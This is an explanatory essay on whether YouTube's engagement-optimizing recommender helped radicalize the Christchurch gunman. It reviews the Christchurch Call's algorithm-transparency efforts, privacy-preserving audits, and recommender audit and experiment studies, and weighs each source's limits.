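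Attitudes are hard to observe, so the researchers suggested tracking engagement with, or searches for, terrorist content, as well as engagement with material close to it, such as hate speech or what a platform classes as borderline. Tracking this related material would capture some of the route to terrorist content that a narrow reading of the Call would miss. It would also help because platforms delete terrorist content once they find it, which leaves few cases to study.

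A follow-up report, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022), set out how such a study would run. Outside researchers and company staff would first agree on a design and register it publicly, so that the company could not pick which results to report. Some researchers would then work inside the company to make sure the study followed the design, and both sides would publish a scientific paper. For YouTube or Facebook, the report proposed A/B tests or an analysis of records of past tests, which might include videos the platform only later recognized as terrorist content.

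Their best argument that this was feasible was a study by Huszár and colleagues, which Twitter had already published. The study compared about 11 million users whom Twitter had kept on a feed in date order with 46 million whose feeds the recommender arranged. The recommender amplified every category of political content, though it generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones. Twitter revealed no personal data or trade secrets by publishing the study, which makes it hard to argue that a company can't safely publish such research. But the results are about politicians' posts on a different platform, so they can't settle anything about YouTube.

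The New Zealand government put Twitter in touch with the Global Partnership, and Twitter informally offered to run the partnership's study in the same way. But Twitter wanted to tie the study to new privacy software, and the discussion did not continue. There is no sign that YouTube or any other company has run the study since.

### The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

The idea of using privacy software carried over into a larger project, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced in September 2022. The partners planned to spend about US$1.5 million over roughly nine months, according to AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software, would build the system, and outsiders would first use it to replicate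 Twitter's study of political amplification. YouTube was not a partner, and RNZ (2022) asked whether the project could do much about extremism without the biggest platforms.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) explains how outsiders can query a company's data without receiving it. The company puts the data on a secure server and gives researchers a mock dataset, which they use to write and test their code. The researchers then send the company their question and code. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data and the researchers get only the answer. The company can also add a little random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can use them to work out facts about individual users.

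The published audits covered LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video site Dailymotion. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that four researchers analyzed 70 million records of how LinkedIn ranked posts and 10 million Dailymotion recommendations. The mock data was tidier than the real data and had few extreme values. It sometimes misled the researchers, who had to revise their analysis as they went.

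At LinkedIn, they found that posts from technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of American jobs would suggest. This probably has more to do with who uses LinkedIn than with its algorithm. At Dailymotion, they used the company's scores for violent and sexual content in videos. The main algorithm recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while two others kept to the milder half. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify the most suggestive videos. The top 10% of videos got 75% of the recommendations.

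The software worked, and outsiders learned things about Dailymotion that they could not have learned from its website. But neither audit looked at terrorist or extremist content, and neither compared users with different recommenders, which would be necessary to learn whether recommendations change people. Dailymotion's score for violence and sex is a poor measure of ideology, since a calm lecture on racial hierarchy would presumably score low.

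Beers and Toner note that in every trial so far, the owner of the data could refuse any request from researchers. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. Without such a requirement, a company with a worrying recommender can stay out of the trials, or take part and refuse the awkward questions.

Knott and colleagues worried in 2022 that waiting for privacy software would cause delay, and pointed out that the Twitter study hadn't needed any. They were probably right, since the initiative's technical report came out in 2024, five years after the companies promised to review their algorithms, and it concerned job postings and suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists possible next steps, including studying more platforms and how content moves between them. Studying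 that movement would suit the gunman's case well, because he used YouTube, Facebook and the message boards together.

### The Call since 2024

The Christchurch Call Foundation, a charity that now supports the Call, registered in New Zealand on 27 May 2024 and was still on the register in 2026. In the year to March 2025 it received about NZ$3.7 million and spent about NZ$2.3 million, according to the Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. In March 2026 the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, awarded it a two-year grant to expand its work. The Canadian government has also funded it.

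Some of that work still concerns algorithms. The Foundation's partnership with ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, aims partly to redirect users away from terrorist and violent extremist content, using shared information about algorithms. But the partners intend their tools for smaller online services, which have fewer staff to deal with such content. YouTube has enough staff and tools, and a study of its recommender would still need the company's consent or a law compelling it to cooperate.

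## Does the case show that engagement-optimizing algorithms radicalize people?

According to the AI Incident Database's entry on the Christchurch attack (Incident 89), a New Zealand government report indicated that YouTube's recommendation algorithm "played an important role in the terrorist's radicalization". The Commission did not indicate this, and it never examined the algorithm.

The entry has one source, the article that Wired published when the report came out. Algorithms do come up there, but it was a government spokesperson who raised them, in an email to the magazine. The spokesperson wrote that the algorithms that keep people watching "can also promote harmful content once individuals have shown an interest". This is a remark about platforms in general. It doesn't mention the gunman, and it assumes that the interest comes first. Wired also wrote that, according to the report, YouTube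 and other platforms were "instrumental" in radicalizing him, and whoever wrote the entry probably ran the two statements together. (The entry also lists YouTube users as the people harmed, although the victims were people at prayer.)

Most large studies since 2020 are evidence against the general claim that YouTube's algorithm promotes extremist videos, at least for the system YouTube has run since 2019. Writers often treat this general claim, too, as settled, as *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) both do.

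### Creators and smaller platforms

Becca Lewis, whom Wired interviewed for the same article, puts more of the blame on creators and on how YouTube pays them. In 2018 she described a network of channels, from mainstream conservatives to open white nationalists, that worked together and led viewers toward more extreme videos. In her account, creators do much of the optimizing for engagement themselves, because they earn more when more people watch. This gives them a reason to become more inflammatory, and she says her data showed them doing so over time. In her view, YouTube adjusted its algorithm and removed some people but left this incentive in place.

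Some recent evidence fits her account. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) compared what channels published with what a panel of Americans watched between August 2021 and August 2022. Among people whose views grew more extreme, angrier new videos predicted angrier viewing about three days later, and angrier viewing also predicted angrier new videos. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that either caused the other, and both could have been reactions to the news.

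Schulz and Sherman (2021), in *The Christchurch Report Points to Better Avenues for Internet Reform*, emphasize the gunman's devotion to far-right celebrities. The Commission's report mentions Blair Cottrell, founder of the Australian far-right group United Patriots Front, most often. The gunman commented about 30 times on the group's Facebook page between April 2016 and January 2017, and donated A$50 to the group. Schulz and Sherman also warn that critics focus on the biggest platforms and give far less scrutiny to smaller companies, such as file-sharing sites and payment processors. Researchers have since found hundreds of the gunman's posts on 4chan, which makes this warning look even stronger.

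### The argument, step by step

The argument that algorithms radicalize people has five steps:

1. YouTube trains its recommender to maximize the time people spend watching.
2. Extreme videos hold some viewers longer than other videos do.
3. The recommender therefore steers those viewers toward extreme videos.
4. Watching the videos changes their beliefs.
5. A few of them turn to violence.

Imogen Richards, an academic, presented the first three steps to an Australian Senate inquiry. The Parliament of Australia's *Extremism and the online environment* quotes her as saying that platforms promote "addictive material in pursuit of virality". She was describing social media as a whole, not the gunman's viewing.

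*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, a 2016 paper by three Google engineers, describes how YouTube chose which videos to recommend. YouTube had too many videos to score every one for every visitor, so the software worked in two stages. It first used a person's viewing and search history to pick a few hundred videos out of millions. Another model then estimated how long the person would watch each of these if YouTube displayed it, and ranked them by that estimate. The engineers preferred watch time to clicks because ranking by clicks favors videos with misleading titles that people soon abandon.

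Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking on a news clip and would watch it for three minutes. The clip's expected watch time is 0.3 minutes. If the viewer has a 5% chance of clicking on a long political monologue but would watch it for 20 minutes, its expected watch time is one minute, so it ranks higher. The calculation doesn't include a video's politics, so the software favors an extreme video only when it predicts that this viewer will keep watching it.

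There is some evidence that extreme videos hold their audience. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) found that typical members of far-right and "anti-woke" audiences watched up to almost twice as much a month as typical members of left-wing, centrist and right-wing audiences. But people devoted to a subject tend to watch a lot of it, so this doesn't mean that the same videos would hold anyone else.

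In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more worrying version of the argument. In the usual version, the software caters to tastes the viewer already has. Russell points out that software trained to maximize clicks can also get more of them by changing the viewer, because it can choose better for someone whose clicks are easy to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable. The software could push viewers toward such views without understanding politics, as long as some sequences of recommendations make people more predictable and training reinforces those sequences.

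Russell's argument depends on whether training reinforces recommendations that make people more predictable. The ranking model in the 2016 paper was trained to predict how long someone would watch the next video, and its training didn't reward it for how a recommendation changed that person's tastes a year later. Russell's mechanism would be more likely in a system that engineers trained on long-run engagement. It could also arise without anyone training for it, if a version of the recommender that made people more predictable won an A/B test, though most such tests are probably too short to detect a change that takes years. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect the effect in a sufficiently capable system, but it isn't evidence that YouTube had such a system when the gunman was forming his views.

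The evidence from Christchurch covers only some of the five steps. It shows that the gunman watched far-right videos, held extremist beliefs and turned to violence, but not whether he found the videos through recommendations, searches, subscriptions or links from other sites. Anyone who cites him as a victim of the recommender assumes the third step, the one that most needs evidence.

### How other viewers reached extreme videos

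Recommender audits use test accounts, real users' browsing records or experiments to measure what a recommender shows. They can at least indicate how often recommendations lead people in general to such videos. However, most of the good data come from after YouTube changed its recommender in January 2019, and the gunman did most of his viewing before then.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 281 channels into three groups and used 72 million comments to trace who moved between them. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "alt-lite" disowns white supremacism but entertains ideas such as the Great Replacement, and the "alt-right" openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier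 commented only on the two milder groups. This shows that people were moving toward more extreme channels in the years before the attack, but the comments can't be used to determine why.

The same team also collected more than two million YouTube recommendations without logging in, between May and July 2019, just after YouTube's change. They then simulated a viewer who started at an alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations at random. The viewer came across the alt-right in about one in 25 attempts when following recommended channels, and about one in 2,000 when following recommended videos. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warned that YouTube might have promoted alt-right videos more widely in earlier years.

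Tests using accounts with no viewing history also miss the effect of personalization. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues argued that such tests probably underestimate the problem. They gave automated accounts a viewing history before testing them, and concluded that YouTube did direct right-wing accounts toward extreme videos, although the videos grew only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations.

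The best evidence from the gunman's period comes from Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who analyzed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Just before a far-right video, viewers had visited a page outside YouTube in 41% of cases, another YouTube video in 36%, and YouTube's homepage in 8%. Even if the recommender led to every view in the last two groups, it would account for about 44% of the total, or somewhat more if autoplay was running in background tabs. That is a large share, but we can't tell from it how the gunman himself reached far-right videos.

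Hosseinmardi and colleagues also reasoned that if recommendations pulled people toward the extreme, far-right videos should become more common as a session went on, but they found no such increase. This is a weak test of radicalization over years, especially since 80% of sessions consisted of a single video. The more useful monthly figures show that in a typical month about 2% of the "anti-woke" audience moved to the far-right one, while 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. The researchers say that their results apply to the population and show "little" about the possible radicalization of individuals.

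Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to record what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans, as well as what they watched, between July and December 2020. By the study's strict definition, a person entered a "rabbit hole" only if they followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel than the one they were watching and did not subscribe to any channel of that more extreme kind. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, which sounds negligible, but to 3% of participants, which does not, and neither figure is obviously the right one to quote.

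Most viewing of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one. About half of all views followed a visit to another site, and 9.3% followed a visit to an alternative social media site, a category that includes 4chan. These viewers sound much like the gunman. However, Chen and colleagues add that the people most open to such videos may have been radicalized before YouTube changed its system. In that case, a study done in 2020 would miss how these subscribers came to want the videos.

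Findings also depend on how researchers label channels. Chen and colleagues class Stefan Molyneux's channel as extremist, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put it in the alt-lite. If YouTube led someone from mainstream news to Molyneux, Chen and colleagues could count that as a rabbit hole, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues would say the person hadn't yet reached extreme content. This disagreement affects how studies would classify viewers like the gunman, who gave money to Molyneux's organization.

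### Would they have watched the videos anyway?

Browsing records alone can't show what someone would have watched without the recommender. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tried to estimate this with automated accounts that imitated 125 real people, most of them chosen because they watched far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations instead, with one taking the top "Up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

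The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a related experiment, bots switched from following a far-right viewing history to following a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

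These results are good evidence that the recommender alone did not push people further right, but weaker evidence that it had no part in what they watched. The histories came from people who used YouTube with its recommender running, so the comparison is between a person choosing with the recommender's help and the recommender alone. The bots can't show what that person would have watched without recommendations. Even if the average suggestion is moderate, someone who always picks the most extreme of 30 suggestions can still use the list to find more extreme videos.

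The histories are from October 2021 to December 2022, and the team ran the bots in early 2023. Testing the older system would mean rebuilding YouTube as it was before 2019, which the researchers believe is impossible. The newest audits can't test that system either. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) is about news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) is about how tracking across websites affects YouTube's recommendations.

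### Do recommendations change beliefs?

A recommender that shows someone mostly extreme videos can radicalize them only if the videos are persuasive. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 participants. In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some were offered two videos from each side, while others were offered three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that disagreed.

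The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Of the few detectable effects on policy opinions, the largest was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and the researchers still concluded overall that short-term effects are minimal. Because they made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, their result is also relevant to the system before 2019, unlike most results in this literature.

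The study is less relevant to the gunman. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, while his exposure lasted years. Liu and colleagues also avoided topics such as white nationalism on ethical grounds, which is understandable but means that no participant saw the kind of video at issue. They say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that the ranking of posts on X can affect users' political feelings, at least slightly. In a ten-day experiment during the 2024 American election campaign, changing how many hostile political posts 1,256 people saw moved their feelings toward the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. The argument that engagement-optimizing algorithms radicalize people depends heavily on whether such shifts add up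 over years or fade within a week.

Chandio and Nithyanand asked people about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for a cause, asked again a year later, and compared 52 people who had become more extreme with 286 who hadn't. The first group watched videos with about 7% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But their exposure to both fell during the year in which they became more extreme, which doesn't fit well with a simple account in which watching more angry videos makes people more extreme. The researchers measured only what people watched, so it is unknown how much of that viewing came from YouTube's recommendations.

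### Rare effects

These studies are all about typical viewers or fairly small groups, and terrorists are very rare. Suppose recommendations tipped one user in ten million toward violence. A platform with two billion users would produce 200 such people. A study of 1,000 users would have a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them, and even a panel as large as the 309,813 Americans would have only about a 3% chance. A researcher who included one of these people would see one odd viewing history among thousands, with no sign that it mattered. So recommendations could have helped to radicalize the gunman even if the audits are all right about the average viewer.

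The gunman's history can't show the average effect of engagement-optimizing algorithms, and it is very weak evidence about whether they have a rare radicalizing effect. Among Chen and colleagues' participants, 91% visited YouTube, so nearly any recent attacker will have used it. We would also expect a far-right attacker to watch roughly what the gunman watched, whether or not the videos changed his mind.

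Recommendations could also, in rare cases, steer people away from violence. If they distracted one user in ten million who was heading that way, by offering him something duller, nobody would ever hear of those 200 people. Given what the bots were recommended, this isn't much more far-fetched than the idea that recommendations push a rare user toward violence.

Epidemiologists usually study a rare disease by comparing patients with healthy people. To study radicalization this way, researchers would compare people who committed attacks with people who once had similar viewing habits but didn't. They would look at what YouTube recommended to each group before anyone in it held extreme views. For the gunman's generation, this would be possible only if YouTube had kept its recommendation records from the mid-2010s and shared them.
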